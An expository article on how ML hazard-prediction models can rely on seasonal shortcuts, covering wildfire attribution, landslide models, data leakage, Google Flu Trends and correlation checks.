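A model trained on the original data ranks the July day as much more dangerous than the January day. If event-free days are instead spread evenly over the year, which is closest to reality if events are rare, the January day ranks slightly higher. All the percentages are far too high for real use because they assume one event day for every event-free day, but the order of the two days does not depend on that ratio. So someone can accept that the season matters and belongs in the model, and still object to the model's ranking.

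The July day may be even safer than calculated. The calculation adds the effects of season and wind as if each worked separately, but soaked vegetation hardly burns in any month. A model that adds the two will overestimate the fire risk on wet summer days even if it has the right weight for the season.

Whether a model's dependence on season is a shortcut can depend on when the model is used. If a fire service runs it only in July and August, the model adds nearly the same seasonal amount to every day's score, which leaves the ranking of those days unchanged. If the service also runs it in December, the same weights lower the scores of days when dry wind makes a fire likely, so the dependence on season becomes a shortcut.

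### What feature attribution can reveal

In *From Black Box to Insight*, Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what wildfire models rely on. They trained five models on 998 examples from California and tested them on another 250. Each example had 11 days of data on rainfall, temperature, wind and season. Accuracy ranged from 72% for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to 79% for a transformer, a type of neural network. With so few test examples, chance could account for much of that range.

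Vu and colleagues then applied SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features. SHAP starts from the model's average output and adds the features of one example in turn, measuring how much each changes the output. It averages these changes over every possible order of the features, so the credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average. Temperature features received the most credit in California, and the season also ranked high. In the transformer and one of the tree-based models, the summer indicator was the strongest season feature. The researchers concluded that the models were broadly consistent with the known physics of wildfire, which in their view makes the predictions more trustworthy.

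A model that had learned only "summer means fire" would produce much the same SHAP results, since it would also credit temperature and summer. The invented dataset shows why SHAP cannot separate the two readings. In one possible world, the season causes events and temperature merely follows the season, as in the original dataset. In another, temperature causes events and the season matters only because it changes the temperature. We can choose the strength of the heat effect so that both worlds have the same chance of an event at every temperature, with and without dry wind. A model that receives temperature and wind but no date then gets the same training data from both worlds and learns the same rule. SHAP depends only on the model and the data, so it also assigns the same credit in both worlds. On a 25 °C day with dry wind, it assigns +1.38 to temperature and +0.85 to wind, in log-odds.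 Yet warming a day in the cold half of the year from 10 to 25 °C doesn't change the chance of an event in the first world, while in the second it raises that chance from 20% to 80%.

Adding the date to the data would help in principle, because the two worlds differ on days above 17.5 °C in the cold half of the year and days below it in the warm half. Only about 6 of the 200 days are of either kind, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from them.

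A model trained on the California data could plausibly be relying on the season. The 14,976 daily records cover about 41 years and divide exactly into 1,248 blocks of 12 days, presumably 11 days of input and one day to predict. If so, the event-free examples come from all times of year, and the season helps a model identify them. *California Weather and Fire Prediction Dataset (1984–2025) with Engineered Features* (2025), whose fields match the ones that Vu and colleagues list, has one row per day with a yes/no flag for a new wildfire, and no field for place or humidity. A model can hardly learn from this which places are dry enough to burn. The accuracies would be more informative next to the score of a baseline model given only the date.

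Vu and colleagues ran SHAP only on fires that the model being explained had predicted correctly, to get consistent and reliable explanations. This leaves out the missed winter fires and the false alarms in summer, where a seasonal rule would be visible.

They also trained a transformer on Mesogeos, the Mediterranean dataset. It reached 87.2% accuracy with all 24 features, 83.9% with only the ten that SHAP ranked highest, and 80.1% with only the ten ranked lowest. Always answering "no fire" would score about 67% if the test data had the dataset's usual two event-free examples per fire. The features overlap so much that even the ten ranked lowest contained most of the useful information. The ranking is therefore better evidence of which features this model used than of which ones a fire depends on.

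The same dataset offers some evidence for the physical reading. Dew point, a measure of moisture in the air, is usually higher in summer, so a model that used it only to recognise summer would raise its prediction when the dew point rose. The Mediterranean models lowered their predictions instead. They seem to have combined a high temperature with a low dew point, which together mean dry air. This evidence is not conclusive, because *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that a feature can receive negative credit either because it lowers the risk or because it is a suppressor, which helps the model only by correcting another feature. Dew point could be cancelling the seasonal part of temperature, but the model would then still be relying on the season less than the high credit for temperature suggests.

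Vu and colleagues checked their results with LIME, another attribution method, which mostly agreed with SHAP on the weather features. This makes it less likely that the results are a quirk of SHAP, but LIME explains the same model and is no better than SHAP at showing whether a feature causes the outcome.

Theoretical work suggests that the difficulty extends beyond one study. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for fairly flexible models, a family of methods that includes SHAP can fail to beat random guessing at tasks such as identifying misleading features, though SHAP may do better on a particular model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated, as temperature and day of year are. *Causal SHAP* (2025) proposes estimating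 the causal links between features first and adjusting each feature's credit to match. For season and temperature, though, that estimate would rest on the same handful of unusual days. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. To test for a seasonal shortcut, one could change the temperature of a January day and see how the prediction changes.

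### A seasonal term for landslides

Steger, Moreno and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering seasonal effects of triggering and preparatory precipitation*, explicitly included season in their model, then tried to work out what it stood for. They studied shallow landslides in South Tyrol, a mountainous province in northern Italy, from 2000 to 2020. For each landslide, they sampled days without a landslide from the same slope before it failed, spaced at least 30 days apart and balanced across months and years. They then removed days with almost no rain, because a model can score well on those without learning anything about landslides. This left 581 landslides and 2,251 wet days without one.

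Steger and colleagues' model fits a smooth curve to each of three variables: the rain that fell over two days (triggering rain), the rain over the 28 days before that (preparatory rain), and the day of the year. Other terms let the effect of rain vary with the season and let the effect of each rain amount depend on the other. Two more terms account for differences between years and places, partly because some years have more complete records than others. They set those two terms to zero when making predictions.

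The model's AUC was 0.87 on the data used to fit it. It averaged 0.83 when tested on one held-out year at a time and 0.84 when tested on one held-out calendar month at a time. The landslides and event-free days in each monthly test come from the same month, so the season can hardly help to rank them, and rain must account for nearly all of the 0.84. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the model correctly classified 81% of landslides and 79% of wet days without one.

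The remaining seasonal effect is large for preparatory rain. With 150 mm, the model gives a score above 0.6 in mid-February but only about 0.2 at the end of August. Triggering rain has a fairly constant effect all year. Steger and colleagues say the day-of-year term captures the seasonal variation that rainfall doesn't explain. They attribute this variation mainly to vegetation, which takes up water and shields the soil in summer, and to a lesser extent to temperature and melting snow.

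This interpretation is plausible, but the model includes no vegetation or snow measurements that could confirm it. They suspect that the day of the year only partly makes up for the missing snow data, since scores were lower in spring, at 0.75 to 0.80. They also warn that a seasonal term can pick up gaps in the winter record. Such a gap would have made winter look safer here, but in the model, less preparatory rain is needed to cause a landslide in winter.

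The day of the year is a proxy by the earlier criteria, because the date itself does not cause landslides. It is a reasonable proxy for warnings in South Tyrol over the next few years, because plants there come into leaf at roughly the same time each spring. It would mislead in a year of very late snowmelt, and it would become a shortcut if the model were used in another climate. Direct measurements of snow and vegetation would be safer in both cases.

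The study also shows that balancing the seasons too strictly can hide differences in risk between them. Wet days are more common in summer, but November had the most landslides. Steger and colleagues kept the natural distribution of wet days, and so found that an average wet day in November is more dangerous than one in summer. They say they would probably have missed this if they had drawn the same number of wet days from every month.

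### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested with information that would not be available in real use. A seasonal shortcut uses information that is available but unreliable. The season is not leakage, because every forecaster knows the date.

In *Which Site, and When*, Kahn, Arjel and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems while studying floods from glacial lakes and landslides in the Himalaya. The recorded position of a lake that had burst was often on the rugged ridge of debris that had dammed it, while that of a comparison lake was on flat water. Ruggedness at the recorded point would therefore have separated the two groups for reasons unrelated to danger. This is leakage, because the place where a dam breaks is recorded only after it breaks. They removed the leakage by averaging each feature over a 500-metre radius.

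Terrain and climate acted as a geographical shortcut. They seemed to identify dangerous sites with an AUC near 0.9, largely because the recorded disasters cluster in wetter mountain ranges. When disaster sites were compared with similar sites nearby, the AUC fell to 0.76 for large lake bursts, 0.71 for landslides and 0.54, no better than chance, for small floods. A forecaster knows which range a lake is in, so no information leaked, but knowing the range doesn't help to choose between neighbouring lakes.

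Leakage can also come from the way modellers split their data. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (*Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, 2026) examined outages on the US East Coast from 2018 to 2023. They selected the 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had unusually many customers without power. Each example was one county on one date. XGBoost models used features such as wind, rain, temperature and soil moisture to predict either the number or the share of customers without power.

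With a random fifth of the examples held out for testing, the models explained 44% to 49% of the variation in the share of customers affected and 32% to 36% of the variation in the number affected. Essus and colleagues then held out whole states and whole events. The table gives the range of average errors in each test across three sets of input features.

| Held out for testing | Error in share of customers (percentage points) | Error in number of customers |
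|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of examples | 5.5–6.0 | 1,720–1,807 |
| One state at a time | 6.1–6.2 | 2,186–2,530 |
| One event at a time | 7.6–8.8 | 2,675–3,347 |

They also compared the models with a null baseline that predicts the same value for every county in the test set. For Delaware and Massachusetts, the models consistently did worse than this baseline. When they held out whole events, the models consistently beat it on the share of customers only for hurricanes, and no model meaningfully beat it on the number of customers. This is a harsh comparison because the baseline uses the test set's own average, which nobody would know before a storm, so a model could lose to it and still be somewhat useful. Even so, the random split made the models look much better than they were.

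The random split inflates the scores because it puts counties from the same storm in both the training and test sets. If a test county has five neighbours, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set for the same date is 99.97%. Those neighbours had almost the same weather and often a similar level of damage. The model can match them without a date column because the combination of temperature, dew point and soil moisture at four depths differs from one date to another. Five well-placed yes/no questions are enough to single out one of 28 dates, and the decision trees in this study could use eight in a row. A tree can therefore learn that a certain level of soil moisture goes with 30% of customers losing power, when that level only identifies one storm. The rule works for the held-out counties from that storm but not for the next storm.

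The errors fit this account. When a state is held out, other states hit by the same storm stay in the training data, so the model can still identify the date, and the error in the share of customers hardly rises. The error rises clearly only when the whole event is held out. Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because a new storm can also be unlike any in the record, and even a model without leakage would predict such a storm poorly.

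Holding out events one at a time may still leave a small leak. Two of the 28 dates are 20 and 22 June 2019. Holding out one leaves the other in the training set, and soil moisture changes little in two days. A safer split would also remove dates within a week or two of the test event from the training set.

Holding out whole events, like splitting by year, does little to reveal a seasonal shortcut. All six hurricanes in the study struck between 4 August and 29 October, and all eight winter storms between 1 November and 12 March. When Hurricane Ian is the test event, the training data contain the other five hurricanes, all from the same part of the year, so a model that only expects large outages on warm, humid days in late summer and autumn could still do well.

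## What happens on dates unlike those in the record

A seasonal shortcut fails on out-of-distribution dates, which can arise in three ways. An event can come at an unusual time of year, as the Marshall fire did. The season can shift or lengthen. Or the climate can warm, so that a temperature once typical of May becomes common in March. These changes often happen together, but they don't all make the same learned rules fail.

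### Three changes to the invented dataset

The table shows how three rules, chosen using the original dataset, perform after each change. The date rule predicts an event on every day in the warm half of the year, the temperature rule on every day above 17.5 °C, and the wind rule on every day with dry wind.

| Version of the dataset | Date rule | Temperature rule | Wind rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 78% | 70% |
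| Events and non-events equally common in each half | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Event season one month earlier, temperatures unchanged | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| Event season and warm weather both one month earlier | 70% | 78% | 70% |
| Event season starts one month earlier, ends as before | 75% | 73% | 70% |
| Every day 3 °C warmer, events unchanged | 80% | 76% | 70% |

The date rule misses all 20 cold-half events in the original data, and its accuracy drops to 50% when such events become as common as warm-half ones. The wind rule catches 14 of the original 20, and its accuracy stays at 70%. The AUC of a model that combines season and wind, using weights fitted to the original data, falls from 0.86 to 0.60. Wind alone achieves 0.70, so including season now makes the ranking worse.

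The rows with an earlier season assume that events and non-events are spread evenly over the six months of each half. If the event season starts and ends a month earlier, the last month of the cold half gets the warm half's mix of event and non-event days, and the last month of the warm half gets the cold half's mix. The date rule loses about ten points for each month the season shifts. The temperature rule loses nothing if the warm weather shifts too, so temperature can be a safer proxy than the date.

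Seasonal shifts so far have mostly been smaller than that. *A multivariate index for estimating seasonal shifts from temperature curves* (Kariyawasam, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compares daily maximum temperatures at 91 Australian weather stations in the first and last decades of 1965–2024. The midpoints of spring, summer and winter came roughly a week earlier in the last decade, and the cooler half of the yearly cycle was about six days shorter. A one-week shift would lower the invented date rule's score by about two points.

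Fire seasons may have moved further. *Predicting the Containment Time of California Wildfires Using Machine Learning* (2025) cites a finding from the University of California, Los Angeles, that California's fire seasons advanced by 6 to 46 days between 1992 and 2020. If the season still ends when it used to, this advance would lower the invented date rule's accuracy by one to eight points. With a 46-day advance, the rule would miss 35 cold-half events instead of 20, which matters more to a fire service than the modest drop in accuracy.

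Warming also does more harm than the drop in accuracy shows. When every day is 3 °C warmer, the temperature rule loses only two points of accuracy, but its false alarms in the cold half rise from about 2 to about 10. It also catches about two more cold-half events, but only because it flags more days.

### How Google Flu Trends chose its searches

The best-documented failure of this kind is a public health model, Google Flu Trends. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate current flu activity from web searches, one to two weeks before official figures came out. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produces those figures using ILINet, a network of clinics that report the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness.

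In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues compiled weekly counts for 50 million of the most common US searches and tested how well each one alone matched the CDC figures. They had 128 weeks of figures for each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points. The number of independent observations was much smaller, because neighbouring weeks and regions resemble each other and the data covered only four flu seasons. Many of the 50 million searches could match four winters of flu just by being popular in winter.

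Ginsberg and colleagues ranked the searches by fit and found that the top 45 together gave the best match to held-out data. All 45 seemed related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 did not, including searches about high school basketball, whose season roughly coincides with flu season. Performance dropped steeply when the team added the 81st search, "oscar nominations". Critics have since written that the team removed such terms by hand, but the team's paper describes an automatic cutoff, which happened to fall above the unrelated terms.

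Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2017) found more seasonal search terms in *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation*. They used a public Google tool to find the 100 searches that best matched national flu figures from June 2004 to March 2009. Only 21 were about flu, and many of the others were about spring break, basketball or baseball's spring training.

The remaining search terms still track the season when basketball is left out. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that, by volume, 42% of the original model's searches concerned complications of flu such as pneumonia, 16% related diseases such as strep throat, 12% antibiotics and 12% cold and flu remedies. Only 2% contained the word "flu". Critics called the model "part flu detector, part winter detector" because people have many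 reasons besides flu to look up bronchitis or cough medicine in winter.

The developers' own test could hardly have revealed this, because it covered another ordinary winter season. They checked the model on 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, and found an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures. The CDC had also supplied no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the model had never been fitted to a summer.

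### The 2009 pandemic

A new strain of H1N1 flu reached the United States in spring 2009, when flu is normally in decline. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, compared the original model with ILINet during two waves of the flu. They also assessed an updated model that Google launched on 24 September 2009. The errors below are root mean square errors, in percentage points of doctor visits. This measures typical error but gives extra weight to large misses.

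| Period | Correlation, original | Correlation, updated | Error, original | Error, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic (September 2003 – March 2009) | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| First wave (March – August 2009) | 0.290 | 0.945 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second wave (August – December 2009) | 0.916 | 0.985 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Both waves together | 0.912 | 0.989 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The original model's correlation collapsed in the first wave, but this is hard to see in the combined figure for both waves, which mostly reflects the second wave because flu activity varied much more then. In the second wave, the original model tracked the rise and fall of flu well but greatly underestimated its level, and its typical error was nearly four times as large as before the pandemic.

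Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) judged the original model's estimates for the first wave more harshly in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. They measured how much flu-like illness exceeded its usual seasonal level and found the model's estimates of this excess 30 to 40 times too low. From May to August 2009, its national estimates showed no excess illness. In New York City's worst week, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the model's highest estimate for New York State as a whole was 1.4%.

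Yet Olson and colleagues also report that the model explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures during the first wave, which seems to contradict the correlation of 0.290. Cook and colleagues used different weeks, starting a month earlier and leaving out the two weeks around the start of May, when media attention was greatest and reported illness spiked. A few such weeks can largely determine a correlation over a short period. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, so a model can have a high correlation while missing nearly all of an epidemic.

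### What the September 2009 rebuild changed

Google trained the updated model on the original training period plus the weeks from 29 March to 13 September 2009, and allowed it to use less common searches. The number of searches in the model rose from about 40 to about 160, with 11 appearing in both versions. Searches for general or specific flu symptoms rose from 8% of the search volume to 69%, while searches for complications and their symptoms fell from 48% to 17%. Searches for related diseases fell from 16% to under 1%, and the updated model included no searches for antibiotics.

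One would expect this if the dropped searches had partly been proxies for winter. Those terms matched the flu figures less well once the training data contained an epidemic outside winter. The larger pool of candidate searches may also explain some of the change.

Google had trained the updated model on nearly all the weeks of the first wave, so its correlation of 0.945 for that wave doesn't test it on new data. The second wave is a better test, although its first six weeks were also in the training data. The model did well nationally in the second wave, but its estimates for New York City rose and peaked three weeks early.

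### Rival explanations

Cook and colleagues offer several explanations for the original model's failure. People searched less for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. The virus arrived in spring and summer, when people with flu may use different search terms. People with mild illness may have been more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks, which would raise the official figures but not necessarily the number of searches. Olson and colleagues add that the pandemic affected younger people than usual and varied greatly from place to place.

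The most useful evidence comes from models that Cook and colleagues built, each on a single search term. Before the pandemic, the models for "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all followed the official figures closely. During it, the "symptoms of flu" model still did, but the other two gave estimates that were too low. If a greater readiness to see a doctor had been the main cause of the low estimates, all three models should have given them. The choice of search terms therefore seems to have mattered a great deal.

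That still leaves two possible explanations for why searches about bronchitis and pneumonia stopped tracking flu. The searches may have tracked it in ordinary years partly because other winter illnesses rise at the same time, which would make them seasonal proxies. Or the pandemic may have led to fewer complications per case, perhaps because the patients were younger, in which case the searches failed because the disease had changed rather than because of the season.

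The second wave peaked in October, about ten weeks before the earliest peak of the previous six seasons, so a model that partly detected winter would also have given estimates that were too low then. But the original model's estimates peaked in the same week as the official figures, so it must have picked up some real flu activity. Nearly every category of search also gave estimates that were too low during the pandemic, which suggests a broader change in search habits. The seasonal shortcut probably contributed to the failure, but its share is unknown and hard to estimate because Google kept the full list of searches secret.

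Hansen and colleagues warn that seasonal searches unrelated to flu are useless in an off-season outbreak, but their results show why developers might keep them. They tested models from April 2009 to July 2015, a period that includes the pandemic. Among models that also received past flu figures, those using searches chosen to match the regular seasonal pattern had the lowest error (0.28, against about 0.31 for most alternatives), although only three of the top five searches concerned flu. Hansen and colleagues refitted these models every week on the latest two years of data, an advantage the original Google model lacked. Recent flu figures can also reveal an unusual outbreak when the searches do not.

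### The later overestimates

Google Flu Trends also greatly overestimated flu levels between 2011 and 2013. According to Olson and colleagues, the updated model's estimate of excess illness in the 2012–13 season was 2.68 times the official level. At the peak, the model estimated that 10.6% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, compared with 6.1% in the official figures.

These errors are poor evidence of a seasonal shortcut, because the flu season peaked in late December and a model that had learned only to expect flu in winter would have estimated an average season. Olson and colleagues suggest that media coverage changed how people searched. Google had also changed its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which can affect how often people search for a term even when the amount of illness stays the same.

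In *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019) show how such a link can drift. They fitted five simple models to searches about how long people with flu are contagious. The models matched three flu seasons well, then severely overestimated the peaks of the next two. These searches are about flu, so removing unrelated seasonal terms would not have prevented the error.

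### When the same temperature belongs to a different date

Warming affects a model that uses temperature as a sign of summer, even if every event still comes at its usual time. Suppose that, in the invented dataset, warming raises the temperature on a day in the cold half of the year from 15 °C to 18 °C. A model trained on temperature alone would increase its estimated chance of an event from 25% to 57%, while the true chance stays at 20%.

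Warming has the same effect as moving the day in the calendar. If the invented temperatures followed a smooth yearly wave and kept their average for each half of the year, they would run from about 6 °C in midwinter to 29 °C in midsummer. With 3 °C of warming, a mid-spring day would then look about 15 days later. A midwinter day would look about six weeks away from midwinter, because average temperatures change slowly at that time of year. If heat causes some of the events, part of the higher estimate is correct, and how much depends on how far temperature is a driver rather than a proxy. A model that uses only the date would miss any real increase in risk.

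Actual warming is uneven over the year. Kariyawasam and colleagues found that between 1965–1994 and 1995–2024, Australian maximum temperatures rose by less than 1 °C for most of the year, but by more than 1 °C on each of the 71 days from late July to early October. If a model relied on temperature there, warming would therefore distort its predictions most in late winter and early spring.

Adapting a model to new conditions is difficult if the record contains nothing like them. Jiang and Sun (2026) note in *PyroAdapt* that climate change shifts the seasonality of fire weather, so links learned from past fires may not hold in the year the model is used. Their method finds the five most similar past examples for each new one and retrains the model on them. They point out that the search always returns five examples, however poor the match. For an unusually warm winter day, the closest matches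 in weather could be ordinary spring or autumn days, and retraining on those would reinforce a seasonal error.

Weather models provide separate evidence that training on the past can tie a model to an older climate. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined forecasts for the northern winters of 2020 to 2025 from two AI weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu. The forecast land temperatures resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The average error was at most 0.45 °C, though FourCastNet's hottest tenth of nine-day forecasts were 0.91 °C too cold. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) reports a similar cold bias over land in simulated warmer climates, although overall forecasting skill stayed good. These models predict weather, not disasters, so neither result tests for a seasonal shortcut.

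### Wildfire attribution in California

Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested fire models trained on today's climate by applying them to a different one. Attribution studies estimate how much climate change has altered the chance of an event. Their study used 17,910 daily records of wildfires in California from 2003 to 2020. In 380 of them, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres in a day.

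They trained five kinds of model to predict this extreme growth from weather and land features. They then replaced the temperatures with those of a pre-industrial climate or a very warm end-of-century climate (the high-emissions scenario SSP5-8.5), and adjusted the dryness of the air and dead vegetation to match. They left wind, rain and land features unchanged. The change in the predicted chance of extreme growth is their estimate of the climate's effect.

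The models had similar AUCs, from 0.86 to 0.89, but their results for individual days often conflicted. For 42% of the extreme days in the pre-industrial comparison and 51% in the end-of-century comparison, the models differed on whether climate change raised or lowered the chance of extreme growth. Averaged over all days, the risk rose with warming in every model. Estimates of the increase so far ranged from 22% to 40%, but estimates of the further increase by the end of the century ranged from 26% to 140%.

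Chou and colleagues also ran simulations with known answers, because the models' disagreement alone could not establish which was wrong. They treated one model's predicted probabilities as the truth, drew 300 sets of artificial outcomes from them, and trained all five kinds of model on each set. They repeated this with each model as the truth, which gave 7,500 results. The median error in the estimated risk ratio was about 3% for the pre-industrial climate and about 17% for the end-of-century one.

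Test scores were poor predictors of these errors. The correlation between AUC and the size of the error was −0.26 in the pre-industrial comparison and 0.11 in the end-of-century one. The gap between the average predicted chance and the actual share of extreme days was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.87, but that correlation fell to 0.23 under the stronger warming.

On the real data, the same gap grew from 0.08 percentage points on the coldest days to 2.9 on the hottest. Part of this increase may reflect more frequent extreme growth on hot days, which allows larger errors. In the simulations, the "true" risk in a hotter climate is a prediction from a model trained on the present climate. The simulations therefore measure how well one model can reproduce another's predictions, and the real error could be larger.

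These results are consistent with the seasonal mechanism but do not show that it caused them. The models did not take the date as an input, and Chou and colleagues did not compare winter fires with summer ones. Temperature could still have stood in for the season, but all the training examples came from days when a fire was already burning. Most such days presumably fall in the fire season, so the training data would contain less contrast between summer and winter than a dataset that included event-free days from the whole year.

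Ordinary difficulty with extrapolation could produce the same errors. A decision tree gives the same answer for every temperature above its highest cutoff, so it cannot predict a further rise in risk beyond that point. That may be why LightGBM, which is built from decision trees, gave the lowest end-of-century estimate, 26%, while logistic regression gave 117%. But a random forest, also built from decision trees, gave 127%, so this explanation is incomplete as well.

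## The point-biserial correlation as a first check

Before training a model, a developer can check whether temperature might act as a seasonal proxy by measuring how strongly it correlates with events, first over the whole year and then within each season. The point-biserial correlation measures the relationship between a continuous variable, such as temperature, and a yes/no variable, such as whether a day had an event. The whole-year figure is easy to misread because a proxy and a real cause can produce the same value.

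### The formula and the test

$$r=\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ is the mean temperature on event days, $\bar{x}_0$ is the mean temperature on event-free days, $s$ is the standard deviation of temperature across all days, and $p$ is the share of days that are event days.

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation with events coded as 1 and non-events as 0. Pearson's r divides the covariance of two variables by the product of their standard deviations. The average label is $p$, so an event day lies $1-p$ above it and an event-free day lies $p$ below it. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two mean temperatures, the event days average $(1-p)\Delta$ above the overall mean and the event-free days $p\Delta$ below it. Weighting each group by its share of the days gives the covariance:

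$$p(1-p)^2\Delta+(1-p)p^2\Delta=p(1-p)\Delta$$

The standard deviation of the label is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the covariance by this and by $s$ gives the formula above. *smartcor* (Harshvardhan and Ranjan, 2026) gives a longer proof for finite samples. The match is exact only if $s$ uses a divisor of $n$ instead of $n-1$. The last step of the proof omits this condition, but with 200 days the difference is only 0.25%.

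The usual test of whether r differs from zero is

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of days. With 200 independent days and no real link, $t$ would fall outside ±1.97 only 5% of the time.

In the invented dataset, event days average 22 °C and event-free days 13 °C, with an overall standard deviation of 8.5 °C. Half the days are event days, so r = (9/8.5) × 0.5 ≈ 0.53 and t ≈ 8.8. A correlation this strong would almost never arise by chance, yet temperature has no effect on events in this dataset. Event days and event-free days both average 25 °C in the warm half of the year and 10 °C in the cold half, so r is 0 within each half.

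### Why the pooled figure is not enough

We can identify temperature as a seasonal proxy because its correlation is 0.53 over the whole year but 0 within each half. The whole-year correlation alone would not be enough, as two altered versions of the dataset show.

| Version of the dataset | r over all days | r within each half |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.53 | 0 |
| Event days 2 °C warmer than event-free days in the same half | 0.61 | 0.20 |
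| Event days 3 °C warmer, but mostly in the cold half | 0 | 0.34 |

In the second version, heat makes events more likely, but the pooled correlation is only slightly higher than in the original. In the third, 60 of the 100 event days fall in the cold half of the year, and 60 of the 100 event-free days fall in the warm half. Event days are 3 °C warmer than event-free days in each half, averaging 26.5 °C compared with 23.5 °C in the warm half and 11.5 °C compared with 8.5 °C in the cold half. Over the whole year, both groups average 17.5 °C, so pooling completely hides the link between heat and events. Wet-snow avalanches might follow this pattern, since they need snow on the ground but tend to happen in mild weather.

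Even with no link, r would seldom be exactly 0 in real data. With 100 independent days in each half, it would fall between about −0.20 and 0.20 in 95% of samples. A test on one half alone would therefore miss the 2 °C effect about half the time. Using anomalies (temperatures minus the long-run average for the place and date) makes the test more sensitive because all 200 days can go into a single correlation. For the second version, this correlation is 0.24 and t is 3.5, compared with 2.0 in each half.

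### The three correlations

The full check has three steps:

1. Correlate temperature with the event label over all days.
2. Repeat this within each month, or on anomalies.
3. After training, correlate temperature with the model's score on event-free days only.

Single months often contain too few events for the second step. In the invented dataset, the 20 event days in the cold half of the year come to three or four a month. A developer can instead subtract each month's average from both the temperature and the 0/1 label, then correlate what remains across all months.

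The third step leaves out event days because a good model's scores will correlate with anything that correlates with events. In the invented dataset, the score of a model that uses only dry wind correlates with temperature at 0.21 over all 200 days, although wind and temperature are unrelated within the event days and within the event-free days. On event-free days alone, the correlation is 0 for this model and 0.68 for a model that uses wind and the date.

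| Pooled r | r within seasons | Temperature and score, event-free days | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Near 0 | Clear | Temperature is a seasonal proxy, and the scores follow the season |
| Clear | Near 0 | Near 0 | Temperature is a seasonal proxy, but the scores do not follow it |
| Clear | Clear, same sign | Clear | Temperature also tracks events within seasons, so the scores may be partly justified |
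| Near 0, or opposite sign | Clear | Any | Pooling hides or reverses a link within seasons |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Clear | The link may be curved, or the model may use something else that varies with temperature |

"Clear" has to mean large compared with the sampling error, since no fixed value of r works for every dataset.

### Rare events and fixed cut-offs

The factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ makes r depend on how many event-free days the developer includes. The factor is 0.5 when events make up half the data and about 0.1 when they make up 1%. If the invented dataset had 9,900 event-free days instead of 100, with each group's temperatures distributed as before, the correlation would fall from 0.53 to 0.12. Temperature would still separate the groups equally well, with an AUC of 0.80.

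Events can make up an even smaller share of real data. The dataset in *Harnessing Machine Learning for Rain Induced Landslide Detection and Analysis* (Gupta, Otudi and colleagues, 2025) has 46,904 records from the American Midwest, of which only 70 are in the class with a high probability of landslides. With that share of events, the invented temperatures would give a correlation of about 0.05.

A rule such as "ignore anything below 0.3" would therefore flag temperature in a balanced training set and miss it in a realistic one. Astronomers use the same statistic to choose features for classifiers. *Comparing Multi-class, Binary and Hierarchical Machine Learning Classification schemes for variable stars* (2019) calls correlations above 0.45 strong, but warns against judging a feature's importance by linear correlation. In *Fifty Years of Pulsar Candidate Selection* (2016), each of eight features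 correlated weakly with the label in at least one of three datasets and more strongly in others. One possible reason is that the datasets had different shares of positive examples.

Cut-offs based on p-values have the opposite problem, because a weak correlation can pass them. In the version with 10,000 days, r is only 0.12 but t rises to 12.4, because the sample is so much larger. This can happen even in modest samples. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a feature inside a language model and reports r = 0.14 with a p-value of 0.006, a correlation that accounts for about 2% of the variation.

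A better measure for comparing datasets is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It is 9/7.2 = 1.25 in both versions of the invented dataset, however many event-free days there are.

### Seasons that a straight line misses

The point-biserial correlation measures only a linear relationship. Suppose 80 of 100 event days fell in spring or autumn and 80 of 100 event-free days fell in summer or winter, split evenly within each pair of seasons. Both groups could then have the same average temperature, making r equal to 0, even though the rule "spring or autumn means event" would be right on 80% of days.

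The correlation can also miss a single seasonal peak. If floods follow the spring snowmelt, they peak about a quarter of a year before temperature does. NOAA's *WRIT seasonal correlation mapping page* warns that two variables offset in this way can have a correlation of zero even when one determines the other exactly.

Correlating events with the day of the year does not solve this problem, because dates are circular. Events clustered around New Year have day numbers near 1 and near 365. Their average is about 183, the same as for the whole year, so the correlation is again close to zero. The remedy is to correlate the label with the sine and cosine of the date, the two terms that modellers use as date features, and combine the results:

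$$R^2=\frac{r_s^2+r_c^2-2r_sr_cr_{sc}}{1-r_{sc}^2}$$

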